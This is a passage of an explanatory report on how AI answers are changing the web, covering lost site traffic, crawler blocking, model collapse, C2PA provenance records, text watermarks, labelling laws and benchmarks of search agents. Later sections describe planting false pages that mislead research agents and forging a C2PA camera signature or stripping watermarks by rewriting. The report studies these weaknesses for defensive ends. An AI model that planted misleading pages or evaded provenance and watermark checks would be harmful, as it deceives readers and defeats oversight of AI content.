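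Part of the decline has other causes. A former chair of the foundation's board wrote in The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, that page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9% from 2016 to 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports a study of 12 language editions of Wikipedia that found no fall in use after ChatGPT's release, only slower growth in languages where ChatGPT was available. Evidence about editors matters more for the supply of facts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise research by Lyu and colleagues, who found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others, with weaker evidence that people edited them less.

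The clearest fall in new material is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can find the answer later. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The votes that posts received hardly changed, which suggests the site lost good questions as well as trivial ones.

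Reddit may have gained from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. The Overviews cite and link to Reddit unusually often. AI search may therefore be shifting original writing toward forums as well as reducing it, though forum comments are a poor replacement for news reports.

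News publishers report the largest traffic losses, but they also have the most to gain from reporting them. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by 89% in the worst case (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). In a survey of premium publishers cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, visits from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

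Some publishers have already cut back or closed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI Overviews two years into that period, so they can't have caused the whole decline. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Closures like this reduce the supply of original sources, but nobody has counted how much original reporting has disappeared because of AI answers.

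### Which sites keep AI crawlers out?

Website owners can use robots.txt, a text file that crawlers are supposed to read first, to list which crawlers may access their site. Obeying the file is voluntary, but owners can also block a crawler by refusing its requests.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In the table, GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when they are needed to answer a ChatGPT user's question. The other two crawlers are Anthropic's. The percentages in the first four rows cover only sites with a robots.txt file.

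| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Disallowed at least one AI crawler, May 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Disallowed GPTBot, May 2025 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Disallowed ChatGPT-User, May 2025 | 45.3% | Under 3% |
| Actively blocked ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Actively blocked Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Popularity doesn't fully explain the gap. The two groups behaved alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites, but differed clearly among less visited ones. Some publishers also follow the news about AI companies closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had allowed the crawler partial access blocked it completely.

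These rules can distort what an agent reads even if no page changes. Suppose ten pages address a question, eight from reputable sites and two from misinformation sites. If the agent obeys robots.txt and each group blocks it at the same rate as ChatGPT-User, it can read on average about 4.4 of the reputable pages and 1.9 of the misinformation pages. The share of readable pages that come from misinformation sites is then about 31%, compared with 20% of the original ten.

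That example overstates the problem for some tools. Some AI companies pay for access to sites that are otherwise closed. Others rely on a conventional search index, and few publishers can do without Google's. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. If crawlers ignored it and only active blocking stopped them, there would be little distortion, because the two groups actively blocked ClaudeBot about equally often. Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that the imbalance in blocking may lower the quality of AI answers, but they didn't test this. A test would have to compare the same agent's answers with and without access to the closed sites.

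Blocking also affects research about the web. By May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable news sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. Surveys that use Common Crawl therefore probably include too few pages from reputable news sites. This shouldn't change their estimates of the overall AI share much, because news is a small part of the web.

Many sites block crawlers because of the cost. According to slides by Wikimedia, bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular articles, which are copied to servers near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centre.

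### Can payment replace visitors?

A newspaper that opts out of AI Overviews on its own doesn't win its readers back. Google can still summarise the same story from another source, and Agarwal and Sen argue that readers would be unlikely to click on the newspaper's link either way. In September 2025, a US judge declined to require Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products, because no publisher had testified. Radsch says regulators in Britain, the EU, Brazil and India are still examining the issue.

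Licensing pays publishers for the use of their work. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation charges companies like Google and Meta for access and limits how fast some other crawlers can collect pages. According to Abu-Fadel, Google was still piloting licensing and testing payments in October 2026. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones. They also point out that licence fees replace lost ad income but not the chance to win subscribers, and could leave publishers dependent on Google.

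In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, began testing payment per crawl, which lets a site charge for each page a crawler fetches. When a crawler requests a page, the site can reply with a price, and the crawler's operator either pays or doesn't get the page. This spares small publishers from negotiating contracts, but they earn nothing if the operator doesn't pay. An AI company has little reason to pay for a page that a free site has already reworded, so the scheme works best for facts that are hard to find elsewhere.

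Grants and donations can pay for work whether or not anyone visits the page, which suits public goods such as encyclopedias and local reporting. But Wikipedia's donors are largely its readers, so donations still depend partly on traffic.

These payments don't help a source that receives more material than its editors can check. arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

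The cap may have prevented a larger rise, but it can't stop growth from more people submitting one or two papers each. It also treats a careful researcher with three finished papers the same as someone who generated three in a day. A selective archive is useful to an agent because somebody has looked at each paper first, and that check weakens if the number of papers grows faster than the number of moderators.

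### When AI answers become sources

Some AI answers already become web pages that other AI tools find and use. About one in six pages that AI search tools cite appears to be AI-generated, and the invented disease bixonimania spread from fake papers to chatbot answers and a peer-reviewed article.

In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues simulated a feedback loop by having language models answer questions from a collection of documents, adding the answers to the collection, and repeating the process. AI text increasingly ranked above human text and pushed it out of the top results. The accuracy of the final answers changed much less. In this experiment, the loop mainly reduced the variety of sources, which would make any errors harder to notice.

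How fast errors build up depends on which pages AI tools read. Suppose 5% of the original pages are wrong and nobody corrects any errors. In each round, the tools write as many new pages as there were originals. They base each new page on one existing page and turn 2% of correct claims into errors.

| Pages that the tools draw on | New pages wrong in round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
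| Only the newest pages | 6.9% | 14.1% | 22.4% |
| Any page, old or new, at random | 6.9% | 9.3% | 10.4% |
| Only the original pages | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

In the first row, every page is a copy of a copy, so each round adds its errors to all the earlier ones. Reading old pages as well slows the growth in errors, and going back to the original stops it. Real tools also compare pages and sometimes catch mistakes, so these rates are only illustrative. But search engines often favour recent pages, which makes real conditions more like the first row on subjects where publishers keep rewording the same story.

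### Model collapse

The training loop is slower because it runs through the data that developers collect for their next model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. The output got worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

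Rare information disappears first. In a simple example, 1,000 pages each contain one fact found nowhere else. A model writes 1,000 new pages, each repeating a random existing one, and the new pages replace the old. By chance, about 370 of the facts aren't repeated and are lost for good. After ten rounds, only about 160 facts are left. The model never makes a mistake, but facts still vanish because it draws a limited sample each time.

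The result is different if the old pages stay. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, found that small language models stopped deteriorating when each generation trained on the original data and all the generated data together. They also proved a limit for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error caused by noise after *n* generations is *n* times its initial size. If the data accumulate, it is

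1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times its initial size, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its initial size with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The newest data make up only 1/*n* of the total by then, so their noise has less and less influence.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let human and AI text accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size, which is closer to real practice because developers can't train on everything. The models got worse slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that, in some simple models, even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the results. This finding concerns lost improvement rather than progressive decline, so it doesn't contradict the others.

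By 2026, surveys had shown that the web met the condition for these loops. Visokay and colleagues, who found AI text on about a quarter of all pages, expect earlier models to shape the style and conventions of later ones. Dolezal and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether collapse occurs when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web, rather than from successive generations of one model. They expect the later stages of training to suffer little, because developers mostly generate new data for those stages.

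Whether human text accumulates or AI text replaces it therefore matters more than AI's share of the web. So far, human text mostly accumulates, because old pages stay online and developers can keep copies of what they collected before 2022. But some is lost or replaced, for example when a site goes offline or somebody buys a lapsed web address and fills it with AI text. A newspaper that blocks crawlers has a similar effect for any agent that can't read its pages as a result.

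Facts can also become hard to find even when the old text stays online. If the 1,000 original pages in the earlier example remain while AI tools add 1,000 copies per round, no fact disappears, but after ten rounds about 50 of the facts still appear only on their original page, which is now one of 11,000. An agent will find such a page only if its search engine can pick it out from the rest.

Archives help least with new events. They hold years of reports on Bernardo Silva at Manchester City, but an agent could learn that he had joined Real Madrid only from a new report on a page it could read.

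## Can provenance records such as C2PA show which pages to trust?

A provenance record can show which camera, program or organisation signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true. The record usually covers a picture rather than the text around it. Text watermarks, which Anthropic and other AI companies are adding to comply with EU law, show only that a particular company's model was probably used in writing the text.

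### How C2PA works

The main open standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. In its explainer for the current specification, C2PA gives the example of a photojournalist whose camera, editing software and newsroom all support the standard. If the photo shows a flooded street, the process is roughly this:

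1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when, where and on what device the photographer took it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every part of the picture. Changing one pixel produces a different string, and finding a second picture with the same string is practically impossible.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes. A certificate attached to the signature identifies the signer.
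4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer on a trust list.

Anyone can make a key and sign a picture with it, so the list of trusted keys matters as much as the cryptography. C2PA (2025) keeps one trust list for signers and another for time-stamp authorities, which confirm when something was signed. Its Conformance Program covers both.

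When the photographer crops the flood picture, the editing software writes a new record that lists the crop and names the original photo as an "ingredient". The software has to check the original's record at that point, because the new file usually doesn't include the original picture for checking later. The newspaper's publishing system can then sign the final version. The record survives these steps only if every program involved supports the standard.

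| What happens to the photo | Result of a later check |
|---|---|
| Supported software crops it | Valid record that lists the crop |
| Unsupported software crops it but leaves the old record in the file | The record no longer matches the picture |
| Supported software then signs that cropped version | Valid record, possibly with no mention of the crop, which the new signer implicitly vouches for |
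| Someone takes a screenshot | No record |
| A website strips the metadata on upload | No record in the file |

C2PA has a partial remedy for the last two cases. A publisher can hide a watermark in the picture or store its fingerprint, a compact description of how it looks. Software can use either to find a copy of the record online. This works only if somebody stored the record, the picture is still recognisable, and the reader's software is set up to search the right place.

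### What a valid record proves

A valid record on the flood photo proves that somebody with access to a trusted key signed this exact picture and these statements about it. If the picture comes straight from the camera, the camera signed it, not the photographer. The core standard doesn't cover personal identity, though an extension can add a name.

The record doesn't prove that the scene was real or that the page describes it correctly. The photographer could have staged it, or a website could use the genuine photo to illustrate a false story about a different flood. A date and place in the record might reveal that mismatch, but only if a reader or agent compares them with the story. C2PA itself says that provenance information alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

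The signing device can also be compromised. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) got an AI-generated image to pass a check as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which had the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. The attack requires full control of an Android phone, which can then sign any file as if its camera had captured it. Buchanan argues that hardware weaknesses in existing phones make a complete fix unrealistic. He demonstrates that forgery is possible but doesn't show that it is common, and a key that a newspaper guards on its own servers doesn't have this weakness. Still, a trust list that accepts millions of phones depends on the security of all of them.

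### What a missing record proves

To the question of whether people should distrust media without a record, C2PA answers "Maybe." The arithmetic shows why the answer depends on how many honest people use the system. Imagine 1,000 photos, 100 of them misleading, of which one carries a valid record. The rest of the numbers are invented too:

| Share of honest photos with a valid record | Share of photos with a record that are misleading | Share of photos without a record that are misleading |
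|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 68.8% |

In the first row, a record is fairly good evidence that a photo is honest, but the lack of one hardly changes the starting figure of 10%. In the last row, a missing record is a real warning sign, but nearly a third of the photos without one are still honest. The table assumes that people who want to mislead rarely have signed photos. If they put false captions on genuine signed photos, the figures in the middle column get much worse.

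### Why text loses its record

An agent that looks up Bernardo Silva's club mostly reads text, and C2PA is weaker for text than for pictures and video. The standard does cover documents, so a newspaper could sign a PDF of its transfer report. The technical specification also describes a way to embed a record in plain text using invisible characters.

But people rarely pass on whole documents. If a blogger copies two paragraphs of the report, a record stored in the PDF isn't copied with them. A record stored as invisible characters in the text might be, but its hash covers the full text and won't match an extract. Many programs also remove unusual characters when they clean up text, and an agent's page reader may well do this too.

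A signature adds little when an agent gets a report from the newspaper's own website, because the encrypted connection already confirms which domain sent the page. A signature would help most with copies on other sites, but those copies are the most likely to have lost the provenance record.

### How text watermarks work

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it is copied along with the text. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes a simple version. Each time the model picks a word, a secret key splits the reasonable options into two groups, and the model slightly favours one. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured group.

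Suppose that ordinary text uses words from the favoured group half the time and watermarked text uses them 60% of the time, counting only words for which the model had a real choice.

| Words with a real choice | Expected from the favoured group without a watermark | Expected with a watermark | Chance that unmarked text scores as high as marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 25% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
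| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

Claude's watermark uses a refinement of this idea, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the model doesn't favor any group. Ordinarily a random number settles the choice between two equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey", but with the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine it. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match. Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

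Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference between its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those of unwatermarked text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports Kalina Bontcheva's reply to critics who worried that watermarking would make AI writing worse. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. She put the threshold, which the drafters had discussed with major providers, at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

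### How text watermarks fail

Factual statements are hard to watermark because they allow few choices of words. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Likewise, in a sentence that names Silva's club, "Madrid" has to follow "Real". The passages an agent most needs to check may therefore carry the weakest signal, although the watermark could still be detectable across a long article that contains them.

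Rewriting weakens the signal further. Because each word choice depends on the preceding words, changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. If the detector checks each word with the four before it, and an editor replaces one word in five at random, only about 33% (0.8⁵) of the original five-word sequences survive. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks "easily circumvented" and doubt that laws based on them will be adequate.

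Each company also has its own watermark key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from another company's model. Checking a page thoroughly therefore means running many detectors. If ten companies each had a detector that wrongly flagged 0.3% of human pages, together they would wrongly flag about 3%. Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem, because anyone who runs one on their own computer controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

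Few people can run these checks. Anthropic restricts its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected companies that have to check their own output (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies keep tight control of the detectors and the keys. Apart from commercial secrecy, one reason is that a spammer with unlimited access to a detector could keep rewriting a text until it passed. Ordinary detectors need no key, but they make the mistakes described earlier.

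### What a watermark shows about the author

A watermark also does not reliably show whether the ideas in a text came from a person or a model. Stan argues that Claude's watermark marks any text the model wrote or edited, even if it only fixed the grammar, which EU law exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people wrote and Claude only tidied.

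Anthropic's explanation, published shortly after both articles, suggests this is less likely for light corrections. The watermark can only attach to words that Claude chooses, so changing a few commas in a human text may leave too little to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation. A nurse who writes careful advice in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will publish a fully watermarked page, even though all the facts are hers.

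A watermark therefore gives an agent weak evidence, at best, about whether a page is accurate. An agent that relied on it would treat the nurse's page like one that Claude made up entirely, and would miss a false page that a person wrote.

### Who uses provenance records?

Support for C2PA is growing but patchy. Sony, one of C2PA's co-chairs, offers signing for still images from its cameras but not for video, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Its system can also check whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject, which helps detect photos of fake pictures on a screen. Google's Pixel Camera app also signs photos.

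The AI company Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and has a free tool for checking them. By December 2026, it listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including several from before the EU deadline. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

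Publishers and governments also use the records to show that their own material is real. The British government is trialling them on some of its content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Kodera (2026), in a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, writes that broadcasters first saw C2PA as a way to expose fakes, but its role moved toward proving that footage was genuine as AI video became hard to tell from real footage. For technical reasons, Japanese broadcasters can't send the records over the air with a television signal.

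Social media platforms don't always show users a file's provenance information. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social apps, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. That test is more than a year old, and new laws have since given platforms and AI companies stronger reasons to keep and display such labels. Displayed labels can also be wrong. Buchanan got YouTube to describe a video as "captured with a camera" when it wasn't.

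### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on marking that also cover ordinary text. Article 50 creates two separate duties:

| | Companies that provide generative AI | Organisations that publish its output |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect it | Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
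| Applies from | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 |
| Main exception | Assistive functions for standard editing, such as grammar correction | Text that someone has reviewed and for which a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility |

These dates follow a 2026 amendment that changed several of the Act's deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The grace period for older systems has ended. Providers that don't mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

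The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* describes a March 2026 draft that combines signed metadata in the file with a watermark in the content, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories also commit to offering a way to detect their marks. According to the press standards body IPTC, signatories must keep existing metadata marks where technically feasible when their systems transform a file, and must forbid users from deliberately removing them.

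By November 18, 2026, the European Commission had counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The 103 that signed the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

The exceptions leave much of the open web without visible labels. Stan points out that a wholly AI-written article needs no label if a named human signs it off, and that AI-generated marketing copy doesn't need one either. The roofing contractor who uses AI to describe his services is unlikely to need a label. An AI-generated news site that publishes without human review probably does need one, but its operator may be anonymous or outside the EU. The duty on providers covers more text, because the model applies the watermark whatever its user intends. But it can't cover the AI text already online, most of which predates the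 rules.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. An amendment, Assembly Bill 853, delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026. The act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in what their systems generate and offer a free detection tool. From January 1, 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms, including search engines, to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find. Requirements for camera and phone makers begin in 2028.

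China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover text. AI services must add visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, and platforms must check for the hidden ones. Like a C2PA record, a hidden label isn't carried over when someone copies a paragraph into a new page.

### Privacy, small publishers and misplaced trust

The human rights group WITNESS supports transparency rules for AI but warns that provenance records could expose people who make photos and videos. Masnick retells one of its scenarios in the Techdirt article *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software, which by default attaches it to every file she exports. When she later sends a sensitive clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file still contains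 her name. Even without names, someone who collects the times, places and device details from months of published photos could work out who took them and where that person goes.

C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't require anyone's identity. Software can also remove details and sign the edited version, which lets a human rights group protect a witness and still show that a video is intact. This answers the objection to the standard, but not the objection to how companies and governments use it. The filmmaker's software had a setting that would have protected her, but she didn't know about it. WITNESS also worries that a government could make journalists register their identity before publishing signed work, which would require no change to C2PA's specifications. Text watermarks carry less risk of this kind. Anthropic's, for example, contains nothing about the user.

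If signing becomes normal among large publishers, people may trust small publishers less for not signing, even though the standard is free to use and C2PA says it doesn't intend to create such a two-tier system. In the last row of the earlier table, 69% of unsigned photos are misleading, so a search engine would have good reason to demote them. This would also demote photos from a local paper or dog-walking service that never set up signing. Publishers could avoid this if ordinary cameras and website software signed files automatically, but the privacy risk would then reach many more people.

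Labels may also lead people to trust or distrust the wrong pages. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that content is AI-generated. If so, a nurse who openly uses a translation tool could lose readers to someone who removes the watermark from a page of invented advice. Masnick has the same concern about people with disabilities and people who write in a second language. Supporters can reply that a more detailed record would distinguish translation from invention. Unlike a text watermark, C2PA can record individual editing steps.

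### Do search engines or agents use the records?

No search engine or AI company is publicly known to use provenance records to rank web pages or choose sources for its answers. California's upcoming requirement for search engines covers what they show users, not how they rank results. C2PA says its standard is meant partly to give indexers and platforms better information, but its example is a social media platform checking that a news video came from the organisation that posted it.

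Dolezal and colleagues go further and propose that search engines reward "verified human origin". This might help preserve a variety of human writing, but it would be a poor way to select for accuracy. Much of what the Russian front organisation in Latin America published could have legitimately passed a test of human origin. A person can also retype a chatbot's answer and add a valid signature, because C2PA can verify who signed a text but not where its sentences came from.

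The records would be more useful to an agent for the narrower task of checking whether a document really comes from the organisation it names. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. If a ministry signed everything it issued, an agent could check the next document attributed to it. A valid signature would show that the ministry had issued the document, while a missing one would give the agent a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, since nearly all of the ministry's genuine documents would carry a record. This would work even if the rest of the web didn't adopt the standard, but the document would have to keep its record as people passed it on, and the agent would have to open the original file instead of reading a page that quotes it.

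## How well can agents cope with unreliable pages?

In tests, agents cope badly when a plausible page states a wrong answer outright, even when they could find evidence against it. Precise instructions about what to check prevent many of these errors, while general advice to be careful prevents far fewer.

In an invented example, a small company recalls some of its K2 electric kettles, and a woman who bought hers in 2024 asks an agent whether the recall covers it. The company's notice says that the recall covers kettles sold in 2024, but the agent finds five other pages that all say 2025. A local news site got the year wrong, and four AI-written sites reworded its report. A careless agent trusts the five pages because they agree, and cites them all when it tells her that her kettle is safe. Every citation supports the answer, but the answer is wrong, and she keeps using a dangerous kettle.

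### What one false page can do

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four miniature webs from 15,476 invented articles, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without it and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable.

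The benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026) tests newer models on 100 questions that no true page answers directly. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time, so the agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery records. The researchers add one false page, such as a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Share of accuracy kept |
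|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 19% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 27% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 1% |

The two benchmarks are too different to compare. In the first, newer models answer more questions correctly when the pages are good, but they aren't clearly better at resisting false information, since o3 kept a larger share of its accuracy than GPT-5 did.

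Both tests are probably harsher than ordinary searching, where several pages often state the right answer. When DRNOISE replaced one set of records with a page that gave the right answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% (in the single run used for such comparisons) to 63%.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary factual questions and altered real search results to contain an answer that was outdated or easily confused with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. On average, the 14 models repeated the false answer 68% of the time. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated it about half the time. Even when these four had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33 to 40% of the time.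 The 14 models adopted the false answer most often for facts that change quickly, where memory helps least.

### Choosing where to search

An agent can avoid many bad pages by searching only a list of trusted sites. For the kettle, the list might include the product safety regulator's recall register. A list relies on a page's web address, which is harder to fake than an authoritative tone. It would keep out the four rewrites, though planted articles have also appeared in real outlets.

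An agent that reads only listed sites can miss information. A small company's recall may appear only in an unlisted local paper, and a new recall may take days to reach the register. The list may include few sites in a minority language. Many reputable news sites also block AI crawlers, so an agent may be unable to read some of the sites on its list.

The trade-off depends on the mix of questions and on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

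| Questions | Where the agent searches | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 on well-covered subjects | Whole web | 776 | 24 | 0 |
| 800 on well-covered subjects | Trusted sites | 784 | 8 | 8 |
| 200 on local, recent or minority-language matters | Whole web | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| 200 on local, recent or minority-language matters | Trusted sites | 60 | 6 | 134 |

The list cuts wrong answers from 84 to 14 but also loses 72 right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two approaches score almost the same (832 points for the whole web and 830 for the list). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the list scores 802 and the whole web 664. Almost all of the lost right answers would have been to local, recent or minority-language questions, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

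An agent can search trusted sites first and look further only if they have nothing relevant. Once it widens the search, it needs some way to judge the pages it finds.

### Filtering and weighting sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each with an invented source. The models generally preferred facts from government agencies to those from newspapers, and preferred both to facts from individuals and social media users.

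In longer research tasks, a page's style can influence an agent more than the authority of its source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added false documents to the material available to research agents. A single document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. In tests with three documents, the share was 61.0% when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Changing the supposed publisher from a high-authority institution to a low-authority one had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 61.0% to 46.2%. Research papers often contain better evidence than posts, but a language model can imitate their format at almost no cost.

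Agents screen out some answers that don't fit the question. When Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer with an unrelated one, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models repeated it only 12.6% of the time. This screening therefore offers some protection against nonsense but very little against a plausible mistake, such as the wrong year for a recall.

The models in Zhu and colleagues' agents could spot the false documents. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged false, then used three of those five to run the research agents. A model can apparently reject a page when asked to check it, but accept the page's conclusion while writing a report.

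Labels on search results help agents only slightly. Yang and colleagues told six models to consider a reliability label on each search result. The models adopted false answers 75.4% of the time with no label, 74.9% with a "High" label and 70.3% with a "Low" one. Labels that named the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X lowered the rate to between 71.1% and 72.4%, so the choice of source made little difference. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to rate how trustworthy its documents were raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19. Better provenance records would therefore help little if agents ignored them.

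Weighting can also discard good evidence. Schuster and colleagues warn that institutions can drown out people from marginalised groups who know more about the matter. Allaham and Diakopoulos raise the option of leaving out AI-generated sources, particularly if they prove to be of lower quality. That would remove the four rewrites of the kettle story but keep the local report that got the year wrong. It would also remove accurate pages that a model had only translated.

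### Reading the original record

An agent can avoid mistakes in a summary by opening the document it is based on, but GPT-5.4 often didn't do this in the DRNOISE tests. Adding the false page cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. It found at least one true record every time, but the share of tasks in which it found a complete set fell from 45% to 16%.

When GPT-5.4 received all the records directly, it answered every question correctly if the false page was left out and 91% correctly if it was included. It could usually work out the right answer once it had the evidence, so a large part of the problem was that it stopped searching too soon.

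The paper includes a simple model of this. Suppose an agent needs *m* more steps to disprove a false claim, has a probability *s* of stopping before each step, and repeats the claim if it stops early. The chance of a false answer is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If *s* is 20%, the chance is 20% for a claim that takes one step to disprove, 49% for three steps and 74% for six. Raising the search limit doesn't help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

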